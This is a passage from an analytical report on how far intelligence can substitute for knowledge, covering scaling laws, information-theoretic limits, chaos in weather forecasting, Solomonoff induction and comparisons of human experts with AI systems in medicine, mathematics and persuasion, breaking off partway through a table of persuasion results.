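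Sutton's essay is evidence against having programmers write knowledge in by hand. It is much weaker evidence against the premise, because a speech recogniser that learns from thousands of hours of recordings gains more usable knowledge about speech than any team of linguists could have written down. Chess supports Sutton better, because Deep Blue won partly by examining enormous numbers of positions, which this report counts as reasoning. Learned systems are also easier to test than Cyc or people, because researchers can vary the system's size and the amount of data separately and measure the effects.

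### A formula for size and data

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss is the average surprise at the token that actually comes next, measured as the natural logarithm of one over the probability that the model gave it. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent, and lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with a formula that researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law, after one of the models:

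L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes E as the part of the loss that nothing can remove, the second term as the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third as the loss due to limited data.

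As model size N grows without limit, A/N^α shrinks to zero and the loss approaches E + B/D^β, so only more data D can reduce it further. Similarly, the loss of a model of fixed size approaches E + A/N^α as its training data grows without limit.

The original constants were unreliable, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, this gives

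1.8172 + 0.2041 + 0.1974 = 2.219

The table shows what happens when we enlarge the model, the data or both.

| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 100 billion | 2.219 |
| 50 billion | 100 billion | 2.106 |
| 500 billion | 100 billion | 2.056 |
| Unlimited | 100 billion | 2.015 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 2.106 |
| Unlimited | 1 trillion | 1.902 |

Starting from the first row, increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the loss by almost exactly as much as increasing the data tenfold. The gains become unequal if either is increased more than the other. For a model with 500 billion parameters, still trained on only 100 billion tokens, another tenfold increase in size would lower the loss by about 0.02, while a tenfold increase in data would lower it by about 0.11.

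The fitted models had at most about 16 billion parameters, so the table's figures for larger models are extrapolations. The constants are also uncertain. B has a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value, though errors in B and β partly cancel. The original constants, which were unreliable, put the floor for 100 billion tokens at 1.995 instead of 2.015. The formula also fails outside the conditions it describes. Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the predicted loss becomes infinite as the data shrinks to nothing, whereas a model with no training data can still get a finite loss by guessing.

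Tangerine uses the formula to judge philosophy, treating model size as thinking and data as observing. The analogy is loose, because extra parameters also let a model memorise more, and predicting the next word well is only a stand-in for achieving goals in the world. E + B/D^β is also not necessarily a limit on what anyone could learn from the data. It describes models that see each token once and learn in one particular way, and a better learner might get more from the same text.

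### Buying knowledge with computation

Several recent studies come close to directly testing how far more processing can replace more knowledge. They examine the setting that *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes as data-constrained and compute-rich, in which the supply of distinct text is fixed and computing power is unlimited.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. The obvious ways to use more computing power, repeating the text and adding parameters, soon led to overfitting. The models fitted accidents of the training text that don't recur elsewhere, and their loss on new text rose. The lowest loss this approach achieved was 3.75.

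The researchers then strengthened weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages overfitting, to as much as thirty times the usual amount. Performance now kept improving as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Next they tried ensembling, which meant training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. They estimated a limit of 3.17 for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match that.

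These limits come from curves fitted to a few model sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain does not depend entirely on extrapolation, though, because an ensemble of five models that were trained did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times the data. In another test, Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 per cent for a single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion.

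So the floor in the Chinchilla formula depended partly on the training method. Processing the same text better gave some of the improvement that new text would have given. But each improved method levelled off too. Kim and colleagues' estimates suggest that the saving in data stays at about fivefold as the amount of data grows.

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) are less optimistic. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters to find out how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a new one. Their formula replaces D in the scaling law with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of recycled tokens and η runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (as good as new). As D′ grows, η falls, and the total benefit approaches a limit.

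That limit shrinks as models grow. If a model starts with twenty tokens of new text per parameter, Qin and colleagues' fitted constants imply that endless repetition is worth at most about fourteen times the original text for a model with 30 million parameters, but only about four times for one with 600 million. For still larger models they have only an extrapolation, in which paraphrasing stops helping at around 7 billion parameters. Their paraphrases also came from a separate language model, so some of the benefit may have come from what that model had learned from other text.

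The two results don't necessarily conflict, because ensembling and repetition use computing power differently and both teams worked with models far smaller than the leading ones. Training methods also keep improving. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that earlier recommendations were poor partly because they kept the same training settings at every model size. Better methods could therefore let a given amount of computing replace more data than published figures indicate.

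These studies rule out the idea that two systems with the same data must perform about equally well. The argument relies on that idea to get from equal knowledge to equal intelligence. The studies also don't show that a fixed set of data can produce unlimited skill, since none of the recipes did this. Knowledge and reasoning each limit what the other can achieve, as with the Inuit survivors, who needed a teacher, and the chimpanzee, which needed a different brain.

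How much knowledge and intelligence can replace each other depends on the task. Tangerine asks whether you would rather have every research paper of the next fifty years today or an IQ of 200, and expects most people to take the papers. For a doctor who wants to know whether a new drug works, that is clearly the right choice, because the papers contain trial results that reasoning alone could not produce. A mathematician might reasonably hesitate, because the proofs in those papers follow from axioms that are already known, and a good enough reasoner could find them without the papers.

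## Calculating the most that given information allows

We can often calculate exactly how well a perfect reasoner could do with the information that a doctor already has.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have illness A or illness B, and a lab test identifies either illness correctly 80 per cent of the time. The doctor sees only the result, "A" or "B". If the result is "A", the probability of illness A is 80 per cent, so A is the best diagnosis, and the same goes for B. A doctor who always diagnoses the other illness is right 20 per cent of the time, and one who sometimes does so falls in between. With only the test result, neither a first-year student nor a machine with unlimited computing power can expect to be right more than 80 per cent of the time.

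We can use the same method for any problem with a fixed list of answers. We find the probability of the most likely answer for each possible observation, then average these probabilities, weighted by how often each observation occurs. The starting odds can make a big difference. If 90 of every 100 such patients have A, the test prints "B" for 18 of those 90 and for 8 of the 10 who have B. Even after a "B", A is more than twice as likely. The best policy is to diagnose A every time, which is right 90 per cent of the time, so the test adds nothing to accuracy.

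More information can raise the highest accuracy an agent can reach, but a single addition doesn't always do so. With even odds again, the doctor could add a second test, also 80 per cent accurate, whose errors are independent of the first's. The two tests agree on 68 per cent of patients, and are then right about 94 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the doctor can only guess, so overall accuracy is still 80 per cent. A third test of the same kind raises it to 89.6 per cent. The second test is still useful for identifying doubtful patients who need a biopsy.

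In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every purpose. If a yes-or-no test is right 80 per cent of the time and a clerk miscopies one result in ten at random, the copy is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of the time. Blackwell proved that nobody can do better with the copy than with the original, whatever the decision, the stakes or the starting odds. He also proved the converse, that if one test is at least as good as another for every decision, adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Many pairs of tests can't be ranked this way. If one test never misses a cancer but raises many false alarms, and another never raises a false alarm but misses many cancers, which is better depends on how much harm each mistake does.

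Blackwell's theorem limits reasoners as well as clerks. Whatever a reasoner computes from a test result, however elaborate, is a processed version of that result, so it can't be a better guide to the illness than the result itself. Information theorists express this as the data-processing inequality. If X is the illness, Y is the test result and Z is anything a reasoner computes from Y without further access to X, then

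I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

People can easily misuse this calculation by leaving out information that the reasoner has. The 80 per cent ceiling applies to someone who sees only the printed letter. The lab's raw readings may contain more information, and a specialist who knows how to interpret them could exceed 80 per cent without contradicting any theorem.

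### What a bit is worth

An even chance between two illnesses is one bit of uncertainty. After the test, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits, so the test provides 0.278 bits of information.

In 1956 John L. Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs (not the Kevin Kelly who doubts superintelligence), showed what such a bit is worth to a gambler. Suppose she bets at even odds on one coin toss after another, and before each toss she gets a tip that is right 80 per cent of the time. Staking everything each time gives the highest average winnings, but the first wrong tip ruins her. To make her money grow as fast as possible in the long run, she should stake 60 per cent of it, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A win then multiplies her money by 1.6 and a loss by 0.4, so it typically grows per bet by a factor of

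1.6^0.8 × 0.4^0.2 = 2^0.278 ≈ 1.21

That is growth of 21 per cent a bet, and the exponent equals the information in the tip. Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved in 1988 that, for investments in general, side information raises the growth rate by at most its information content.

Her accuracy still cannot exceed 80 per cent, but after a hundred bets she would typically have turned £1 into about £235 million, if people kept betting against her. Someone who makes many predictions can therefore gain an enormous lead even with a modest ceiling on the accuracy of each one.

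In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a related limit on how much a controller can reduce uncertainty about a system's state. A controller that observes the system can reduce this uncertainty by more than the best controller that acts blindly, but the extra reduction can be no more than the information it gains by observing.

Suppose a machine has to make a covered coin show heads, but can only turn it over or leave it alone. The coin is equally likely to start as heads or tails. Without a sensor, the machine gets heads half the time. With a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time, it gets heads 80 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty falls by 0.278 bits, which is the most the sensor's information allows. But if the machine can pick the coin up and put it down heads upwards by touch, it doesn't need to know how the coin was lying. The limit therefore depends on the available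 actions as well as on the information.

### Too few patients, and missing ones

Real data usually come from a sample, and a small sample sets a limit of its own. Suppose an old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and a new one might cure 55 per cent. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and a 20 per cent risk of missing one that does. The usual approximation for two groups of equal size is

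n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560 patients per group

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the two error rates. The next bracket measures the chance variation in the two groups, and 0.05 is the difference the researchers hope to detect. Detecting a difference half as large would require about four times as many patients.

If the researchers fix the number of patients in advance and record only whether each one recovered, no cleverer analysis can do noticeably better. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of patients they need. If they already know from good records that the old treatment cures 50 per cent of such patients, they need only one group of about 780, instead of two groups that total 3,120. If age and blood results account for 30 per cent of the variation in who recovers, adjusting for them reduces the number of patients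 needed by roughly 30 per cent.

Good reason to expect success also reduces the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose the old cure rate is known and the new drug cures either 50 or 55 per cent of patients. If the true figure is 55, each patient adds on average about 0.005 to the natural logarithm of the odds in the drug's favour. Moving from even odds to 19 to 1 then takes about 590 patients on average, but starting from 4 to 1 takes only about 310. These savings depend on the prior knowledge being right. If the records overstate the old cure rate, the smaller trial may reject a good drug.

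Chance errors shrink as the number of patients grows, but missing outcomes do not go away. Suppose researchers treat 100 patients and learn what happened to 80 of them, of whom 50 recovered. The other 20 moved away. If none of the 20 recovered, the true share is 50 per cent, and if all of them did, it is 70 per cent. In general:

- lowest possible share = success rate among known cases × share of cases known = 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.50
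- highest possible share = lowest possible share + share of cases missing = 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70

With a million patients and the same proportion missing, the answer would still be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent.

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski base their argument on this problem in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They explain that only a different kind of data or an assumption can narrow the range. Researchers could trace some of the patients who moved, or assume that those patients recovered at the same rate as the rest, which gives 62.5 per cent. A weaker assumption, that the missing patients' recovery rate was within ten percentage points of the others', gives 60.5 to 64.5 per cent. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

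In polling, the range can be very wide. In a poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted had responded. Dominitz and Manski calculate that, without assumptions about the people who did not respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent.

The same gap exists in every comparison of treatments, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on the treatment they didn't get. An ideal randomised trial fills the gap because chance alone decides who gets which treatment. In actual trials, some patients drop out, and some of those who stay don't take their assigned treatment.

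Whether the missing outcomes matter depends on the decision. If the alternative treatment cures 45 per cent, the new treatment is better at every value from 50 to 70. If the alternative cures 60 per cent, the missing outcomes could reverse the choice. There is then no single ceiling, because calculating an expected result requires probabilities for the missing outcomes, and the data don't include them. One response is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall. For estimating the share of patients who recover, that option is 60 per cent, which can't be off by more than ten points. Dominitz and Manski discuss this rule alongside others and stress that there is no consensus on which is best.

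They also conclude that the current kind of AI is not on course to beat people at finding credible assumptions, though they allow that a future approach might. The arithmetic doesn't support that conclusion, because the range from 50 to 70 per cent is the same for people and machines. Their evidence is a reading of published machine-learning research, in which researchers mostly fill gaps by assuming that the missing cases resemble the known ones. This shows what researchers have built into their statistical tools, but it is weaker evidence about a system that could read about why patients drop out of trials and argue for a better assumption.

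### Chaos, pinball and the weather

Heninger and Johnson use the weather to show that ceilings exist. In a chaotic system like the weather, small errors grow so fast that even very precise measurements allow good forecasts only for a limited time. The simplest worked example, from *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), is a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm.

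Picture two balls that start on parallel paths a tiny distance apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different angles, so they leave in slightly different directions. By the time they have crossed the 5 cm to the next disk, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2 × 5 ÷ 2 = 5. After N bounces it has grown at least 5^N times. If the balls start one atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces the gap is

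5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm

which is more than the radius of a disk. One ball could hit a disk in the middle while the other missed it completely. Quantum mechanics rules out a usefully more precise start, so nobody can predict the ball's path beyond about 12 bounces.

Better measurement helps only slowly, because predicting each extra bounce requires five times the precision. Someone who can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it by the fourth bounce. A million times more precision moves that limit to about the twelfth bounce, which is still low but three times the original.

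Heninger also argues that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that performs consistently well. But his own account of professional pinball players is a counterexample. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that returns it to them. This keeps the ball away from the chaotic part of the table, so they can score heavily without predicting 12 bounces.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that the argument would also rule out human planning, yet people live in the same chaotic world and make plans that work. To show that machines could not plan much better, a sceptic would also have to claim that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns, which chaos theory doesn't imply. The reply also notes that fast vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, although its free swinging is a standard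 example of chaos. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's work, likewise accepts that people might be controllable even if unpredictable. Frequent small corrections need only short forecasts, and sometimes, as with the coin, no forecast at all.

Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when their exact course is not. We can't predict the exact weather on a given day next July, but it will probably be warmer than in January. They add that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

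Weather forecasting shows how hard it is to find a limit, even when almost everyone agrees that there is one. The usual figure of two weeks goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. Later simulations put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averages of many forecasts retain some skill for about 23 days. Heninger and Johnson's claim that simulations are useless after ten days therefore sets the general limit too low.

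Machine learning has already overturned one estimate of what past weather data allow. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier calculation which suggested that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models learn from about 40 years and outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures. The earlier figure was the expected wait for a day whose weather nearly matched today's, so it limited only methods that need such a match, and the AI models don't.

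Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and then repeated the process. They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86 per cent less error than the originals, and the worst case improved by 77 per cent. In a smaller set adjusted over 32 days, the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days and some measurable skill for 33.

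Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim say they have shown only that such starting conditions exist. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When the researchers gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, at about four days. The starting conditions contained only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the month of weather they had to reproduce, which makes it less likely that the adjustments simply encoded the later weather. But weather maps are so smooth and repetitive that this many numbers could still encode much of it.

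A more basic problem is that AI weather models don't seem to reproduce the chaos that sets the limit. In the real atmosphere, tiny errors should grow extremely fast at small scales and then spread to larger ones, which is the "butterfly effect" in its strict sense. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found this effect in physics-based models but in none of the AI models they first compared. They even trained an AI model to run the weather backwards, with useful skill 6.5 days into the past. Running the physical equations backwards should fail almost at once, because tiny errors then grow so quickly.

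Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They tested the idea on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. A model trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, and its forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. The version that steps forward a day at a time had useful skill for 9.3 days, while the version that steps forward an hour at a time showed something like the butterfly effect and had useful skill for 2.0 days.

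*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one, also miss the rapid early growth of very small errors. A month-long match in GraphCast is therefore poor evidence that the atmosphere itself is predictable for a month. The work on coarse data does show that a forecaster can gain by ignoring detail, at least when predicting large-scale patterns. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because discarding information can still help a learner that would have used it badly.

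### How little data an ideal predictor needs

All these limits come from information that is missing, scarce or too imprecise. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine learning, asked how quickly an ideal reasoner could learn a law from data that do contain it. His answer is the best mathematical support for the view that human intelligence is far below the limit.

Solomonoff's predictor receives a string of bits, one at a time, and gives the probability that the next bit will be a 1. It assigns every program that could be producing the string a starting weight of 2^(−length), which favours short programs. Programs that predict badly lose weight to those that predict well, and the forecast is the weighted average of all their predictions. AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's theory of intelligence, uses a predictor of this kind.

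Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true law, which may involve chance. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

Σ E[(predicted probability − true probability)²] ≤ (ln 2 ÷ 2) × K

where the sum covers every prediction from the first bit onwards, for ever. The proof has three main steps:

1. The true law is one of the programs, so it starts with a weight of at least 2^(−K).
2. The predictor therefore gives any string at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true law gives it. Its total expected disadvantage against someone who knows the law, measured in logarithms of probability, is at most K × ln 2.
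3. At each step, that disadvantage is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. Dividing by two gives the bound.

For K = 1,000, the total squared error is at most 0.3466 × 1,000 ≈ 347. This limit is no help at the beginning, because always guessing 50 per cent gives a squared error of at most 0.25 per bit and would take at least 1,386 bits to reach the same total. But the limit stays at 347 however many bits are predicted. Over a million bits, the average squared error can be at most 0.00035, which means a typical error of less than two percentage points. A single uncompressed photograph contains more than a million bits, while a program of 1,000 bits takes up the same space as 125 letters of text.

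The bound is on the gap between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, not on how often its guesses are wrong. For a fair coin, a perfect predictor gives heads a 50 per cent chance every time and still guesses wrong half the time. So Solomonoff's result doesn't conflict with the 80 per cent ceiling. It limits how long an ideal reasoner can take to learn that the figure is 80 per cent.

Yudkowsky turned this idea into a story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. Over about seven weeks they send 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture, and then they stop for ten years. Physicists and cryptographers study the picture and settle on two main theories, that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. The first 128 bits of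 the second picture are enough to rule out the leading automaton theories. A few pictures later, the physicists have worked out much of the senders' physics. The senders are slow and not very bright, and the people of Earth eventually outwit them.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he argues that the limit is far higher than people assume, because they expect it to be close to what they are used to. In an example that critics have attacked ever since, he claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity after three frames, though it might not have considered it the most likely theory.

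We can better judge the claim by counting what the frames contain. One frame gives the apple's position, two give its average speed, and three give a single value for its acceleration. Only a fourth could show whether the acceleration is constant. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a LessWrong post, reprints a summary with the more modest claim that people could infer something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. Even that would require clues beyond the apple's successive positions.

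Relativity is much harder to detect. For a fall of one metre on Earth, its predictions differ from Newton's by roughly a billionth of a metre, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. Both theories predict the same pixels, so the frames leave their relative odds unchanged. If relativity is a serious candidate after three frames, it was already one before the first because of its mathematical simplicity. Yudkowsky may be right that a great enough mathematician would consider it, but the video of the apple would contribute very little to that.

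The story supports the sceptics on one point. The best minds on Earth worked for ten years and could not decide between the five-dimensional space and the automaton, then about two minutes of new data settled the question. They might have settled it without waiting if they had used the first picture perfectly, but the story doesn't show whether they could have.

### Objections to the ideal predictor

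No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Giving every program its proper weight requires knowing what each one eventually prints, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can even determine which programs ever finish. Programmers can build approximations that use only short, fast programs, but the bound doesn't automatically apply to them. K is also uncomputable and depends somewhat on the choice of programming language. Nobody knows whether the laws of physics would fit into 1,000 bits.

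*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, makes the related objection that data may contain an answer that nobody has time to extract. For example, a map and a list of cities fully determine the shortest route through all of them, and trying every route would find it. But 20 cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips. The essay claims that a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the life of the universe, even on computers far beyond today's best.

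The number of steps a problem takes by brute force is a bad estimate of how many a better reasoner would need. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, and proved that it was the shortest, by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. Modern cryptography relies on problems for which no such method is known.

The essay's other main example, which doesn't depend on speed, is a man who tells you that he has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence can work out the sex of the third from that. The laws of genetics give only the odds for any particular birth. Most facts that people care about, such as who owns a house or where a ship sank, can't be worked out this way either. If such a fact is a matter of chance, Solomonoff's predictor can also give only the odds until evidence arrives. If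 we instead count the fact as part of the program that produces the data, K grows by the number of bits needed to specify it, and a complete description of the world would need vastly more than 1,000 bits.

How much a reasoner can infer from given information therefore depends greatly on whether it is inferring a law or a particular fact. A short law leaves traces in almost everything, so a small amount of varied data may be enough to identify it. A particular fact may have left a trace in only one place, and a reasoner without access to that place can't recover it.

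The same computer scientist strongly believes that people can build a superintelligence, and objects only to the idea of one that starts knowing nothing. On this account, an intelligent system is fast because it has stored useful patterns and can apply them to new data, as a child who has memorised the multiplication table no longer needs to add repeatedly. Even Yudkowsky's physicists fit this description, since they had calculus, cryptography and computers long before the first star flickered. A machine trained on human science would start with all of that too.

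## Measuring how far people stand below the ceiling

In most fields nobody can calculate the ceiling the way we can for a lab test. But we can sometimes show that it is above the best human performance by finding a machine that does better with the same information, since the ceiling applies to the machine too. Suppose the best doctor is right about 68 patients in a hundred and a machine that reads the same files is right about 74. The ceiling is then at least 74, so the doctor is at least six points below it. If the machine also gets 68, we learn very little, since both could be far below the ceiling.

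In the 1950s Paul Meehl compared clinicians with simple formulas that used the same kind of case file, and psychologists have made such comparisons ever since. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 of these studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in only a few studies. Many of the formulas only added up a few weighted numbers, so an ideal reasoner could presumably learn more from the files.

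People can even do worse with more information. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) cites a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs ("superforecasters") predicted world events more accurately than intelligence analysts with access to classified data. The analysts could read everything the amateurs could, so their ceiling was at least as high. If the comparison is right, they must have performed some way below it, though their results reached the public only through a newspaper column.

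### What can spoil a comparison

People and machines can rarely do the same amount of work in the same time. A forecaster who works with an AI company writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. A half-hour contest between them is a fair test of who will win in practice, but to measure how much people could get out of the information, we should give them the week.

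Giving a doctor and a machine equal data is just as hard, because they bring different knowledge to the same patient file. Either one could win by having more knowledge, even if the other reasoned better from less.

The third problem is that the test questions and answers may have been in the machine's training data, so a high score could just mean that it memorised them. The forecasting site Metaculus (2026) avoids this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. In other fields, examiners have to keep the answers secret.

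### Information that people had and did not use

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a case of unused knowledge in medical libraries. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and helps blood vessels relax. Another group reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go white and numb in the cold, tend to have thick blood, sticky platelets and vessels that tighten too easily. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. In 1986 Swanson combined the findings and suggested that fish oil might help these patients. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge".

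Three years later Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a small trial with 32 patients. Fish oil helped patients who had Raynaud's on its own to tolerate cold for longer, but it didn't help those whose symptoms came from another disease. So the papers Swanson linked contained a good hypothesis that nobody else had noticed, though they didn't prove it. Linking papers this way will also produce plenty of hypotheses that fail. Still, Swanson found this one without doing any experiments, and he wasn't a doctor.

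Photographs can also hold information that experts don't use. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google (2018) trained a neural network on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it identified which was which about 97 per cent of the time. Eye doctors had examined such photographs for generations without knowing that they showed a patient's sex. In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues trained another network and tested it on patients from a different source. It correctly identified the sex of about 79 per cent of them, and of about 85 per cent of those with healthy eyes. The fall in accuracy suggests that some of what such networks learn is specific to one set of patients or cameras, but most of the accuracy remained.

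The network and the doctors did not have equal knowledge, because the network had the correct answer for each of its training photographs and no doctor has ever practised on hundreds of thousands of labelled retinas. Doctors also have no need to practise, since they can ask the patient. Still, the result shows that experts can look at something for a whole career and miss a strong pattern in it.

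Protein structure prediction allows a fairer comparison. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested their methods on proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so no team can have seen the answers. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone of a typical protein to within about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's typical error was about 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 on public archives of sequences and about 170,000 known structures, which the other teams could also use.

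DeepMind's greater computing power gave it an advantage over most of its rivals in reasoning, not in information. AlphaFold was less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, where the archives contain fewer clues. For other proteins, the archives already held enough information, but people had not worked out how to use it. A sceptic could say that people closed the gap themselves, because they designed AlphaFold. Even in that case, human performance before 2020 did not show where the ceiling was.

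### Mathematics, where nobody has to wait for data

New proofs follow from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so mathematicians are far below the ceiling for a reasoner with unlimited time. This doesn't show how far they are below what a real machine could do, and until recently there was little evidence from machines that this second gap was large.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs a maths test called FrontierMath. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from the Chinese outlet QbitAI (September 2026), the best AI score on 50 problems was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 opened in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before.

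The two figures come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answers in the key meant the old set understated what models could do, but this can't explain much of a rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent. A more serious worry is that OpenAI paid for much of the original test and had access to many of the problems, although Epoch held some back.

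A perfect score on FrontierMath wouldn't prove that a machine is above the human level, because mathematicians wrote the problems and know the answers. Each of them probably couldn't solve most of the others' problems in a reasonable time, so the machine would have more breadth than any one of them. But a test with a human answer key can only measure what people can already do.

Open problems have no such limit. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of them, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems listed as open. Bloom replied that the solutions were in published papers he hadn't known about. OpenAI had overstated its result, but the solutions are an excellent example of Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge.

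In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI systems had solved another Erdős problem, number 728, more or less on their own. Tao has warned that many Erdős problems are open because few people have tried them. Such a solution shows that people had left a problem within reach unsolved, but not that the best mathematicians would have failed to solve it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* now takes it for granted that language models can solve important open problems, which changed its author's mind about whether they can reason near the frontier of knowledge.

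### Are trained people already near the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most specific case that people are already close to the ceiling in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected few real-world tasks to be like chess, where machines left people far behind, because many outcomes depend largely on things nobody can know. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

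A reader of AI Snake Oil, the pair's newsletter, suggested why both tasks might be hard for a machine. People with goals of their own notice when something gets in their way, identify it and change their behaviour, so the machine's target keeps changing. Human campaigners face the same problem, so this is a reason to expect a low ceiling, but not to expect either humans or machines to get closer to it.

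#### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

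| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
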